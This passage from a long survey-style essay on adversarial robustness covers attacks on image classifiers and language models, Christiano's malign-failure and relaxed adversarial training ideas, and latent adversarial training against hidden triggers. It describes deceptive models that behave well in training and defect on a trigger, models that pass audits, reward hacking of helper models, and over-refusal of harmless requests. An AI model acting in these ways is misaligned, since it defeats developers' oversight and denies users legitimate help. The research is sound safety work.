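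But the problem also occurs at the standard limit. To get a perfect score on CIFAR-10, a network would have to keep the original label even on the invalid images that Bartoldson and colleagues found, where people would consider that label wrong. The best network is still well short of a perfect score, so real improvement is still possible. The overfitting objection is therefore a reason to interpret the scores cautiously, especially as they rise, but it does not show that the gains on photographs so far have been harmful.

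### How attackers of deployed systems behave

Gilmer and colleagues mostly reasoned about what an attacker would prefer. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues looked for evidence of what attackers do. They searched a public database of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures for "evasion", which returned two results, and "adversarial machine learning", which returned six. They then obtained data from a security company whose detector examines screenshots for phishing pages, which imitate a real company's website to steal passwords.

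In July 2022 the phishing detector was unsure about 9,174 pages. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of them before finding 100 that might be adversarial examples. The attackers had blurred a logo in 23 of these, used cropping in 20 and left out the company's name in 16. These tricks had little in common with gradient attacks, and phishers have used some of them for decades.

This evidence has two weaknesses. A finished page does not show how the attacker made it, and when Apruzzese and colleagues ask in their 2023 slides whether real attackers compute gradients, they answer "We cannot prove it (yet)". The sample also contained only pages that the detector classified with low confidence. It therefore left out any phishing page that an attack had caused the detector to classify as harmless with high confidence, which is the result a skilled attacker would aim for.

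The design of deployed systems is another reason to expect simple attacks. At Facebook, a spammer has to get past checks for automated behaviour, fake or stolen accounts and unusual activity before a model classifies the content of the post. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which check was responsible, so it is hard to query the model thousands of times and learn from its outputs, as many black-box attacks require.

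Query counts can also be a misleading measure of the effort an attack takes. In a 2021 contest, entrants had to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors. The winners, a team of two, used 320 queries but took 42 days. The person in third place used 608 queries and finished in 12 days. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, says the expensive part for a criminal is building a tool that produces varied attacks with no obvious trait in common, not calculating an adversarial example.

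Later work mostly supports this view. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* reports that attacks on commercial cloud services are less effective than research papers suggest. Some of those papers claim success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) calls gradient attacks impractical against systems that detect network intrusions, because outsiders can't see the model's gradients or query it. It relies on earlier work by Apruzzese and others for its claim that nobody has documented such an attack, so the claim isn't based on new observations of attackers.

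*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) notes, however, that real attackers may find adversarial examples without computing gradients. They can try random small alterations, keep whichever works best and repeat. This is much the same search that researchers study, only less efficient.

The charge describes phishing and spam well. It also gives companies a good reason to deal with simple tricks first, perhaps without changing the model. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* argues that other design choices may avoid the risk without the cost and lost accuracy of a robust model. For example, a voice assistant can notify its owner whenever it receives a command. But criminals use blurred logos because they work, and if detectors caught them, more elaborate methods might become worth the expense. Apruzzese and colleagues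 themselves consider it appropriate for researchers to study attackers with perfect knowledge.

### Understanding as a separate aim

Many researchers would reply that they study restricted attacks to learn about models rather than to secure them. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini shows a photograph that a leading model classified as a cat with 88% confidence. After an almost invisible change, the model classified it as guacamole with 99% confidence. Carlini says this is not a real threat, but he thinks it reveals something fundamental about all machine-learning models. In his 2021 slides, he writes that he cares less about whether a defence is robust than about whether "we learn something new". Catherine Olsson's post *Unsolved research problems vs. real-world threat models* (2019) separates the two purposes in its title, and she notes that journalists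 and policy people often confuse them.

Gilmer and colleagues largely agree. They suggest presenting this work as a contribution to machine learning instead of security, and Goodfellow adds in a footnote that such basic research may help security later. A model that changes its answer for no reason a person can see has a defect, whether or not anyone exploits it. This reply refutes the charge that restricted research is pointless, but it is a weaker defence of chasing higher scores, because Tramèr and colleagues showed that a network can become less sensitive to meaningless changes by also ignoring meaningful ones.

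Whether the field has actually been distracted depends on how researchers spent their time. Apruzzese and colleagues examined all 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, or defences against them, that appeared at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 63% ran experiments on images, only 5% considered malware, phishing or network intrusion, and 20% experimented on real systems. This imbalance is harder to defend as basic research because the papers appeared at security conferences. The forum post *Why study perturbative adversarial attacks?* suggests that researchers study these attacks because the problem fits in one short equation, requires no knowledge of any particular industry and is fun.

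It is plausible but unproven that research on restricted attacks distracts from real ones. The survey covers every kind of attack on machine learning, not only norm-bounded ones, and it can't show what the researchers would otherwise have achieved. Many of them might not have been able to work on real systems, because companies rarely let outsiders study theirs.

Gilmer and colleagues cite an older study of spam as an example of the kind of research they would prefer. Spammers were deliberately misspelling the words that filters looked for, and the study's researchers designed a filter to withstand this. The filter could still make mistakes, but it addressed a tactic that spammers were already using.

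## The case for allowing any input and narrowing what counts as failure

Other researchers agree that attackers can submit anything but doubt that developers have to prevent every mistake. They allow any input and count only one clear and serious kind of failure as a catastrophe. For example, a chess program may lose any number of games, but it must never harm its opponent.

Paul Christiano, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, argued for this approach in a 2018 essay on worst-case performance. He wrote that a powerful AI system might do irreversible damage very quickly, so it must perform well on average and also avoid failing too badly on rare or unfamiliar inputs. He thought this difficulty was one of the most likely reasons that aligning AI built with existing methods might prove impossible. He still had some hope, largely because he excluded most failures from the problem.

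### Malign and benign failures

Christiano calls a failure benign when a system meets a situation it cannot handle and performs badly. It may behave erratically or do what an outside attacker wants, much like ordinary software with a security hole. In a malign failure, the system competently pursues a goal nobody intended. Benign failures can still be disastrous when the stakes are high, just as human incompetence can, but Christiano does not think developers can eliminate them in the worst case, or that they need to. Malign failures concern him more because they would consistently work against human values, even without a dangerous situation or an outside enemy.

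He expects malign failures to be easier to remove partly because they are easier to recognise. In a 2019 revision of the essay, he asks only that a model behave "acceptably". Honest mistakes are acceptable in this sense, and so is doing nothing useful. A self-driving car that crashes by mistake has behaved acceptably, but one that deliberately covers up the crash has not. Evan Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019) develops the idea and quotes two conditions that a definition of acceptability has to meet. Developers should be content with a model that always behaves acceptably and performs well on average, and requiring acceptable behaviour should not make a hard task much harder. In the chess example, the rule against harming the opponent gets no harder to understand as the program gets better at chess.

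Christiano's other reason is that training improves only what affects the results on the training data, so a part of the network that is never active on that data cannot become intelligent. Because a malign failure requires intelligence, Christiano infers that it must use parts of the network that are already active during training but happen to do no harm there. Researchers who could read the network's internal computations might therefore spot the problem on ordinary training data, without having to guess the input that would trigger it.

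He compares this to aliens who breed humans to solve mathematical problems. From tests alone, the aliens might conclude that humans faithfully solve any problem they are given. If the aliens could read minds, they might find that the humans cooperate only because they expect to die otherwise, and would behave very differently if they saw a way to escape.

Malign and benign failures can be hard to distinguish. Suppose a system predicts what a person wants, then searches every possible strategy for the one that best satisfies that prediction. If the prediction is slightly wrong, the search will exploit the error, and an ordinary mistake becomes competent pursuit of the wrong goal. Christiano hopes to make the distinction clearer by training systems to be corrigible, meaning that they let people correct them or shut them down, but he calls this hope highly speculative.

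Oddly, Christiano's definition makes a jailbroken chatbot's failure benign, however dangerous the help it gives, because the chatbot is serving an outside attacker. His point about recognition may still apply, because a company can define failure as something narrow and recognisable, such as giving detailed instructions for making a weapon. His point about internal computations is less useful here. The knowledge that helps a poisoner also helps a toxicologist, so its use during training would not look suspicious.

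### Failures that testing misses

The obvious way to remove catastrophic failures is adversarial training with no limit on the inputs. A second system, the adversary, searches for inputs that cause a catastrophe until it can find no more.

But such an input may exist even if a search fails to find one. Christiano supposes, for illustration, that the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds to find. The tenth then takes 17 minutes, the twentieth 12 days and the thirtieth 34 years. With a thousand times as much computing power, testers would find only about ten more. The world is far more complex than any training procedure, so a deployed system will fail in ways its testers never found.

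The doubling is an assumption, but the argument holds as long as failures get steadily harder to find. Narrowing the definition of failure doesn't remove the problem, because testers have fewer failures to find but the remaining ones may be the hardest.

Christiano's response is to make the adversary's job easier. Researchers could use interpretability tools, which partly reveal a network's internal computations, to show the adversary where to look. They could count it as a success if the adversary gets the model to reason in a way that would lead to catastrophe in other circumstances. They could simplify the model's inputs so that the adversary can fake them more easily, or make the adversary more capable. They could also let it alter the model's internal computations directly, which researchers later developed into latent adversarial training. This control needs limits, because an adversary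 with too much of it can make any model fail.

If developers repeatedly train away the failures that interpretability tools reveal, they may end up with a model whose only remaining failures are ones the tools cannot reveal. Unless he had great faith in the methods, Christiano would treat finding even one potential catastrophe as a near miss and seriously rework the project.

This assumes that someone can recognise a malign failure when the adversary produces one. Christiano relies on amplification for this, in which an overseer works with many copies of an AI system and so becomes more capable than the model being trained.

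A commenter on the essay objected that the adversary has to find every way a model could fail, while a catastrophe requires only one. Even if the adversary found them all, it would be very hard to know that it had. A certificate would settle this but requires a precise definition of catastrophe, for which Christiano had suggested using a slow, careful model of the overseer's judgement. The commenter expected such a proof to need far more queries to that model than training would, perhaps by orders of magnitude. This might not hold for a property that is easy to satisfy, such as one that a randomly initialised network already has, and the commenter agreed that the obstacle was not certain. The exchange addressed only how many queries a proof would need, and did not address how anyone could know that a search was complete.

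### Describing inputs that nobody can produce

A search can fail even when the adversary knows exactly what is wrong with the model. In an example from Christiano, a model behaves well until its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a public factoring challenge, then behaves badly. The adversary cannot write down such an input without factoring the number, which nobody had done when Hubinger discussed the example in 2019. But somebody might publish the factors after the model is deployed.

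The example is deliberately silly, but it generalises to any trigger that is easier to recognise than to produce. Hubinger worries most about a deceptive model, which behaves well during training so that developers will deploy it, and then pursues another goal. Such a model could treat any trigger of this kind as evidence that training is over.

In relaxed adversarial training, the adversary only has to describe a class of inputs, such as "any input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". Christiano and Hubinger call the description a pseudo-input. The method works as follows:

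1. The adversary examines the model and describes situations in which it might behave unacceptably.
2. An overseer estimates how the model would behave in those situations. It has to work from the model's internal computations, because it has no actual input to test.
3. Training penalises the model according to the estimated chance of unacceptable behaviour, and the adversary starts again.

Christiano wants the adversary to be able to find a damning description easily if one exists. But it must also remain feasible for a model to behave acceptably under every description. An adversary with complete freedom would make the task impossible, because it could propose "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone", and no model could pass. Christiano would rule such descriptions out. Hubinger prefers to weight each description by how likely it is to come true:

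$$P(\text{unacceptable}) \;\approx\; \max_{\alpha}\; P(\alpha)\; P(\text{unacceptable} \mid \alpha)$$

Here α (alpha) is a description, *P*(α) is the probability that an input fitting it turns up during deployment, and the last term is the probability that the model then behaves unacceptably. Suppose the overseer estimates a 2% chance that the factors of RSA-2048 will turn up and is certain that the model would then misbehave. The product is 0.02, and training penalises the model accordingly. "Any input in French" is much more likely to occur, but its product is close to zero if the model behaves well in French. If the overseer's estimates are right, the product never exceeds the true probability of unacceptable behaviour, and it equals that probability when a single description covers all the bad inputs.

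Hubinger also calculated how little a clean record guarantees. Suppose a model has behaved acceptably in all *n* steps of training, will take *m* steps in deployment, and faces the same mix of situations in both. If every failure rate was equally likely at the outset, the probability of at least one unacceptable act during deployment is

$$\frac{m}{n+m+1}$$

After a million test steps without a failure, the chance of at least one failure in deployment is about 1% over 10,000 steps, but about 50% over another million. The model is fairly safe only if people use it much less than developers tested it, which is hard to ensure for a popular product. The calculation does not work for a deceptive model, because its behaviour depends on differences between training and deployment.

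Relaxed adversarial training shifts most of the difficulty onto the overseer. In Hubinger's version, the overseer is an amplified copy of the model itself, so a model that has already gone wrong might approve its own faults. He suggests that an earlier version, which developers still trust, should check the later ones. If it finds a problem, developers would go back to just before it arose and retrain from there. The overseer also has to make accurate estimates about situations it cannot sample. To do this, it needs interpretability tools that the model cannot fool, which the proposal does not supply.

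ARC, the research organisation Christiano later founded, aims to estimate the frequency of catastrophe. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan to build an estimator that is hard to fool, then train the model until the estimate is acceptably small. This goal is more modest than building a model that never fails.

Other researchers tried ordinary adversarial training with people as some of the adversaries. Daniel Ziegler worked on one such project, a filter meant never to pass a story with an injury. In AXRP's podcast interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), he connects the project to Christiano's division of alignment into overseeing a system's everyday behaviour and avoiding catastrophes.

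### The bird-or-bicycle contest

Christiano was also one of the six people who proposed the bird-or-bicycle contest, in which models had to avoid confident mistakes. In *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, Brown and Olsson (2018) described the goal as classifiers that never make a confident mistake. Brown and colleagues give the example of a home assistant sending a private message. It can ask if it is unsure which name it heard, but a confident mistake sends the message to the wrong person.

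"Unrestricted Adversarial Examples" proposed a contest in which models had to tell birds from bicycles. The task was meant to be one that people could do reliably on any image and that existing networks already did perfectly on ordinary photographs, but that was too complicated to solve without machine learning. To make the task as easy as possible for defenders, the contest excluded any image that was not obvious, such as a bird riding a bicycle or an aerial view of a park. Attackers could photograph real birds, edit pictures together, use 3D rendering software or generate new images with another model.

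A defence had to label at least 80% of a private set of ordinary images correctly, and could abstain on the rest. It also had to withstand every adversarial image submitted earlier. A review board would then choose the most promising entries and offer a small prize for breaking each one. A single confident mistake would break a defence. The organisers would publish the attackers' images every week, and the first defence to survive for 90 days would win half the total prize pool.

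These rules replace the norm with human agreement. An image's label is the one several people independently gave it, so the attacker does not need to start from an existing image.

Permission to abstain may make the task too easy. A classifier could learn to recognise typical photographs and abstain on everything else, and it might win without getting any better at telling birds from bicycles. The organisers accepted this, and stated that a defence could abstain on all adversarial inputs. Abstaining is sensible for a home assistant that can ask again, but less helpful for a car travelling at speed, which has to act even when its classifier is unsure.

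Before opening the contest, the organisers ran a warm-up with three fixed attacks. One limited the change to each pixel, another limited the total change, and the third shifted and rotated the image. The scores below show the percentage of correct answers for the main entries on their leaderboard at 80% coverage, meaning the classifier could leave out the fifth of the images on which it was least confident.

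| Entry | Unaltered images | Limited change per pixel | Limited total change | Shifts and rotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network trained on ImageNet, September 2018 | 100.0 | 1.6 | 4.0 | 92.2 |
| Standard network trained on birds and bicycles, October 2018 | 98.8 | 2.5 | 8.0 | 49.5 |
| Hongyang Zhang and Xin Li, January 2019 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 95.0 | 99.5 |
| Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato, December 2019 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

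All three attacks in the warm-up were restricted, and the last entry appeared to solve it completely. The organisers had never meant a perfect score to count as success. They expected many defences to do well by fitting these particular attacks, and gave this as a reason for holding the unrestricted contest afterwards.

That contest appears never to have taken place. On the project's public page, the organisers still say they are verifying Qin and Uesato's entry and preparing the launch, and they report no attacks or prizes from a main contest. The project produced careful rules for testing a model against any image, but its only reported results concern restricted attacks, so they don't show whether a classifier that is allowed to abstain would have survived 90 days.

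### When the attacker is another AI system

In the contest, as in most security research, the attackers are people. The research organisation FAR.AI argues in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that the attacker may also be another model or the training process itself.

Most plans for aligning a powerful AI system use a second, helper system to train or check it. A common helper is a reward model, a network trained on human ratings to score the main system's outputs. Training adjusts the main system to produce high-scoring outputs. If the reward model gives high scores to some outputs that people would dislike, training tends to steer the main system towards them, which researchers call reward hacking. This can happen without anyone intending it, because the "adversary" can be gradient descent, which FAR.AI describes as a relatively stupid optimisation process.

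A norm limit makes little sense for this kind of attacker. As with jailbreaks, there is no original input to stay close to, and the helper has to judge anything the main system can produce.

FAR.AI subjectively rates the danger by how well the main system can exploit the helper and how strongly training rewards it for doing so. It rates the risk as high when the main system learns from a reward model, and in scalable oversight, where AI systems help people judge work they could not assess alone. It rates the risk as lower when a model only imitates human examples, because nothing in its training rewards a high score from a helper.

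Tools that only audit a finished model are also safer, but some pressure to evade them can remain. If developers restart training with different settings whenever the tool raises an alarm, they may eventually select a model that the tool fails to catch. A model that knows it is being audited might also try to pass, although it would have only partial knowledge of the tests and could not learn by trial and error.

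*Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* gives a related reason to plan for the worst case. Suppose ten clever people check the proposals of an AI system whose goals conflict with theirs. The system will probably find a harmful proposal that all ten miss. A failure rate of one in a billion random tries, as in Carlini and colleagues' example, is not reassuring here because the system does not choose its proposals at random.

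This also complicates Christiano's decision to set benign failures aside. A reward model that gives a bad output a high score has failed benignly, because it has only made a mistake that something else exploits. But that mistake can train the main system to pursue the wrong goal competently, which is a malign failure. Developers who want to rule out malign failures in the main system may therefore also need to make helpers such as the reward model robust against benign failures, or use a training method that tolerates their mistakes.

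FAR.AI also defines failure narrowly, and would consider robustness solved if nobody could practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. A system would still meet this standard if an attacker permanently tricked it into giving up 10% more resources in every trade, or temporarily diverted most of its resources, as long as the losses stayed bounded. FAR.AI is also less worried about outsiders exploiting an aligned main system than about a main system exploiting its helpers.

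Even with this standard, FAR.AI was pessimistic in 2023. It knew of no machine-learning system for a non-trivial task that had withstood a well-resourced attack, and no effective defence against unrestricted adversarial examples outside toy settings. It favoured work on alignment methods that still work when their components are vulnerable, because robustness had already received much attention with modest results.

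Imitative iterated distillation and amplification partly fits this description. A model that has learned to imitate people answers hard questions by sending simpler ones to copies of itself, and developers train a new model on the answers. The model has reason to avoid questions that its copies would get wrong, so the process steers away from their weaknesses instead of searching for them. But one bad answer could still cause errors in all the answers that depend on it.

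## Does robustness to restricted attacks carry over to other attacks?

Mądry and colleagues called robustness to well-defined attacks a stepping stone. It could lead to broader robustness in three ways. The trained robustness might carry over, so that a network trained on slightly altered pixels also handles a rotated photograph. The training method might carry over, so that adversarial training on rotations produces a network that withstands them. Or researchers might carry over only their habits, such as stating the attacker's limits and trying hard to break their own defences.

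Trained robustness would be the most valuable to a developer because it could help against an attack nobody has thought of, whereas a training method helps only once the developer knows what to train against.

### Rotated and shifted images

In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) let an attacker turn an image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to about a tenth of its size in each direction, which leaves the picture recognisable to people. They tried 775 combinations of angle and shift on each test image, and counted the network as correct only if it classified all of them correctly. The table shows the percentage of images that passed.

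| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.0 | 2.8 | 31.4 |
| Small changes to every pixel | 1.2 | 6.0 | – |
| Random rotations and shifts | 95.8 | 58.9 | 32.9 |
| Worst of ten random rotations and shifts | 97.3 | 69.2 | 52.8 |

Training on small pixel changes hardly helped against rotations and shifts on CIFAR-10, and on MNIST it left the network far more vulnerable to them than ordinary training did.

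Adversarial training worked much better when Engstrom and colleagues used it against rotations and shifts. Each time an image came up in training, they tried ten random combinations of rotation and shift and trained the network on the one with the highest loss. This crude search for the worst case raised accuracy under attack on ImageNet by 21 points, while training on random combinations added less than two. It barely lowered accuracy on unaltered images. When they also chose each label by a vote over the networks' predictions for several slightly rotated and shifted copies of the image, accuracy under attack reached 98% on MNIST, 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet.

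Gradient search, the usual way to find attacks, did not carry over well to rotations and shifts. Against the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, it left accuracy at 62.7%. Trying ten random combinations of rotation and shift reduced accuracy to 20.1%, and trying all 775 combinations reduced it to 2.8%. Gradient search gets stuck because the loss has many low peaks as the angle and position vary. Researchers who tested only with gradient search would have badly overestimated how robust the network was.

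### Defending against several kinds of change at once

A developer could respond by listing many kinds of change and training against all of them. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) found that this works to some extent, but that defences against different kinds of change can conflict.

They proved that the conflict occurs in an artificial task where a classifier has to tell whether a hidden label is +1 or −1. It sees one strong feature, which usually equals the label, and many weak ones, which are random numbers slightly correlated with it. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0.03 when the label is +1 and −0.03 when it is −1. One attacker may change every feature by up to 0.06. Another may change any features, as long as the sizes of the changes add up to no more than 2.

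A classifier could add up the weak features. For a label of +1, the sum is 300 on average with a standard deviation of 100, so the classifier is right about 99.9% of the time. An attacker who changes every feature by 0.06 moves the average sum to −300 and reverses nearly every answer, whereas an attacker whose changes can total 2 can hardly affect it. If the classifier reads only the strong feature, a change of 0.06 cannot reverse its answer, but a change of 2 turns +1 into −1. Tramèr and Boneh proved that no classifier for this task can have an average error below 50% across the two attacks, and a classifier that always gives the same answer already achieves 50%.

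Photographs are much more complicated than this, and the conflict was milder on CIFAR-10. One attack could change each number by up to 4, and the other could make changes totaling up to 2,000 across the image. A network trained against the first attack was right on 71.0% of images under that attack, and a network trained against the second was right on 66.2% under the second. When the attacker could use whichever attack worked on each image, those scores fell to 16.4% and 53.1%, respectively. A network trained on the stronger of the two attacks for each image reached 61.1%, compared with the 66.2% a single network could have reached without any conflict.

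Training against two kinds of change did not fully protect a network from a mixture of them. A network trained on both pixel changes and rotations with shifts got 65.7% of images right when the attacker had to choose one kind. When the attacker could combine a smaller rotation and shift with a smaller pixel change, the score fell to 56.0%. The computation needed for training also rises in proportion to the number of attacks included.

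On MNIST, Tramèr and Boneh trained a network against attacks under three norms at once, and it seemed to withstand gradient attacks under all three. Attacks that do not use gradients reduced its accuracy to about 50%. The network had learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold, which left the gradient attacks with no gradient to follow.

### Attacks that the defender did not foresee

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, tested networks on six attacks that were not used in training. One attack limited the sum of all pixel changes. The others warped the image, altered its compressed version, or covered it with fog, snow or patterned noise, searching for the change that most misled the network. The test used a hundred of ImageNet's thousand classes. A score of 100 meant a network did as well as networks trained specifically against each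 attack.

An ordinary network scored 14.0. Training on changes of limited straight-line length raised the score to as much as 50.7 and made the network more robust to every attack except fog. So trained robustness can carry over, even to attacks that look very different from a small pixel change, but in this test it gave only about half the protection of direct training.

The results were worse for the norm used in the standard game, which limits the change to each number. The score peaked at 42.3 with a limit of 4 and was almost the same at the standard limit of 8, but fell to 31.8 at 32. Over the same range, the score against the attack used in training rose from 72.1 to 88.1. Researchers who measured only that attack would have thought the network was still getting safer. These results, which are on photographs, support the argument by Tramèr and colleagues that optimising too hard for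 one norm can do harm.

How well robustness carries over also depends on the strength of the test attacks. Kang and colleagues found that a network trained on straight-line changes withstood mild warping well but failed under stronger warping. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) also recommends testing over a wide range of strengths, and reports that training against warping sometimes reduced robustness to other changes.

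In a later version of the unforeseen-attacks paper, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues used all of ImageNet and eight attacks, including wood-grain patterns, coloured polygons and pixelation. This time the score was the average accuracy under attack.

| Network | Unaltered images | Unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.1% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50, trained on limited changes to each number | 54.5% | 10.0% |
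| ResNet-50, trained on limited straight-line changes | 56.1% | 13.9% |
| ViT-base, trained on limited changes to each number | 76.8% | 25.8% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, no adversarial training | 87.3% | 19.2% |
| DINOv2 ViT-large, no adversarial training | 86.1% | 27.7% |

The networks in the first three rows share the same design. The best adversarially trained one gained about 12 points on unforeseen attacks but lost 20 on unaltered images. The large modern networks at the bottom were more accurate on both without any adversarial training. One of them, ConvNeXt-V2-large, scored 19.2% under unforeseen attacks even though pixel changes of half the standard size reduced its accuracy to zero. Robustness to small pixel changes is therefore not necessary for robustness to unforeseen attacks.

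Restricted training may still be useful for modern networks. The adversarially trained ViT-base came close to DINOv2, a larger network trained on a very large collection of images. Kaufmann and colleagues also combined adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with PixMix, a method that adds variety to the training images. PixMix alone scored 15.0% on unforeseen attacks and adversarial training alone scored 37.3%, but together they scored 45.1%. Restricted training seems more useful as one of several methods than as a complete defence.

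Even the unforeseen attacks were restricted, since each had a fixed form and a maximum strength. The experiments therefore tested whether robustness carries over from one restricted attack to another. An attacker who could submit any image would have many more options.

### A distance closer to human sight

Researchers could also replace the norm with a distance that better matches what people notice. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, measured the distance inside a neural network:

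$$d(x_1,x_2)=\|\phi(x_1)-\phi(x_2)\|_2$$

Here φ(*x*) (phi) is a list of the network's activations for image *x* (the numbers its layers calculate), rescaled to make them comparable. Two images are close if the network processes them in nearly the same way, even if many of their pixels differ.

Laidlaw and colleagues checked the measure by showing people an original and an altered image for one second each and asking whether the two were the same. Across seven kinds of attack at three strengths, the average distance had a correlation of 0.94 with how often people noticed a difference, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The researchers then used adversarial training with a limit on this distance.

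They tested the networks on a hundred ImageNet classes with five attacks that perceptual training had not used, and let the attacker pick whichever worked on each image. The perceptually trained network classified 32.5% of the images correctly, compared with 12.3% for a network trained on changes limited by straight-line distance and 0.5% for one trained on changes with a separate limit for each pixel value. On CIFAR-10, the best perceptually trained network got 27.8%, while a network trained directly on all the test attacks got 21.4%. Training on a broader restricted problem can produce robustness that carries over to more attacks.

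On ImageNet, the perceptually trained network classified 72.6% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 89.1% after ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, the network that scored 27.8% got 28.7% in the standard game, compared with 49.0% for a network trained for that game.

Laidlaw and colleagues also built an attack that searches for any change within the perceptual limit. Under this attack, their ImageNet network classified only 2.4% of images correctly, and no CIFAR-10 network got more than 9.8% right. Withstanding five kinds of barely visible change was therefore poor evidence that a network could withstand other such changes. When Kaufmann and colleagues tried perceptual training on their own set of attacks, it scored 26.2%, only slightly better than the 22.6% for the best norm-bounded training. The perceptual limit also leaves out visible changes that do not alter what the picture shows,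 such as a sticker on an object.

### Small changes inside a language model

There is no good measure of distance between texts, but a language model turns text into numbers before processing it. It splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. Researchers can limit changes to these numbers just as they limit changes to pixels. The altered numbers usually don't match any real token, so nobody could type such an attack into a chatbot.

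If training against these impossible prompts protects a model from real ones, a restricted problem has helped with an open-ended one. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, tested this with the following method:

1. Take a harmful request from a training set, together with a harmful answer and a safe one. The safe answer was always "Sorry, I can't do that."
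2. Search for a small change to the embeddings that makes the harmful answer more likely. The search takes ten gradient steps, and the change to each token has to stay below a limit of 5% to 10% of the average size of an embedding.
3. With the change in place, adjust the model so that the safe answer becomes more likely and the harmful one less likely.
4. Train the model on ordinary conversations as well, so that it stays useful.

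Apart from some safeguards against overdoing either adjustment in step 3, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log f_\theta(y \mid x+\delta)-\log f_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x+\delta)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\log f_\theta(y_u \mid x_u)\big]$$

Here *f* is the probability that a model with parameters θ assigns to an answer. The harmful request is *x*, the safe answer is *y*, the harmful answer is *ŷ*, and δ is the change found in step 2. The last term covers an ordinary prompt *x*ᵤ and its answer *y*ᵤ. A second version of the method replaces the ordinary conversations with a loss that keeps the model close to its original behaviour.

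This resembles the standard game on images, except that the attack is targeted at a particular harmful answer.

Xhonneux and colleagues trained five small models, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, and attacked them with automated methods that write real text. The first version of their training method made every model more robust on average. An attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request succeeded 10% of the time against Zephyr-7B, compared with 40% after R2D2, an earlier kind of adversarial training that used real text. Two other models still failed often against the rewriting attack. The second version of the method did better, and Phi-3-Mini trained with it withstood every attack they tried.

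The robustness came from the altered embeddings. When Xhonneux and colleagues repeated the second version without the attack, the model became no more robust. The method also needed at least 299 times less computing than R2D2, because a gradient search over numbers is much easier than a search over words.

The tests used only 40 harmful requests per model. Even if an attack fails on all 40, its true success rate on similar requests could be about 7%. All the main attacks were automated, so the results don't show how the models would have done against a determined person.

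### The cost in refusals and usefulness

A model can resist every attack by refusing every request, so gains in robustness mean little without a measure of what the model still does. Xhonneux and colleagues found that the usual measures could miss this problem. Widely used knowledge tests leave out the formatting that marks a conversation with a user, and a model may answer well without that formatting but refuse most requests in an actual chat.

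To check for this, they wrote 40 harmless requests in the same style as the harmful ones in the training set, such as "Tell me a story". The model trained with R2D2 often refused them. Models trained on altered embeddings refused far fewer, although they also lost some accuracy on standard tests. Raising the limit on the changes to embeddings generally made a model more robust but less useful. At the extreme, some versions of one model were very robust but had no measurable usefulness.

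When the researchers chatted with the trained models, they found that the wording of a request could matter more than its content. A model might refuse a request phrased as a command but grant it when it was rephrased, whether or not the request was harmful. The models had partly learned to recognise the style of the training set. This is a serious weakness in a defence meant for open-ended prompts, because anyone can rephrase a request.

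### Changes to deeper layers

In latent adversarial training, the adversary changes the activations in a model's hidden layers, and the model learns to behave well anyway. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) used this method against failures that developers have not identified. The method improved robustness on image and text tasks, even though the training contained no examples of inputs that caused the failures.

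One test used models with a hidden trigger, which an attacker can plant by tampering with the training data. The model behaves normally until the trigger appears in a prompt. Developers would have to find the trigger before they could remove it with ordinary adversarial training. A latent adversary might directly produce an internal state similar to the one the trigger causes, without anyone knowing which words cause it. Xhonneux and colleagues, describing this work, note that latent training made the model more likely to forget the trigger in some cases.

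This comes close to what Christiano wanted from relaxed adversarial training, where the adversary does not have to produce the input that causes a catastrophe. But Casper and colleagues used their attack only to raise the ordinary training loss, not to find a particular harmful behaviour. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) applied latent adversarial training to harmful behaviour that persists in language models.

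A limit on activations does not correspond in any obvious way to a limit on what users can type. Some activations within the limit may never arise from any prompt, and training the model to handle them might make it less useful for no benefit. But some activations outside the limit may arise from prompts that people can easily type. Only tests with real prompts can show how well the limit was chosen.

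### Later results and the effect of scale

Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly supports the idea that robustness can carry over from embeddings to text, but it also confirms the drawbacks. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation for the case of linear transformers, a simplified form of the networks behind chatbots. Its upper bound on the model's error under attacks on the prompt falls as training allows larger changes to embeddings. Real language models are not linear, so this result helps explain the effect but does not guarantee it.

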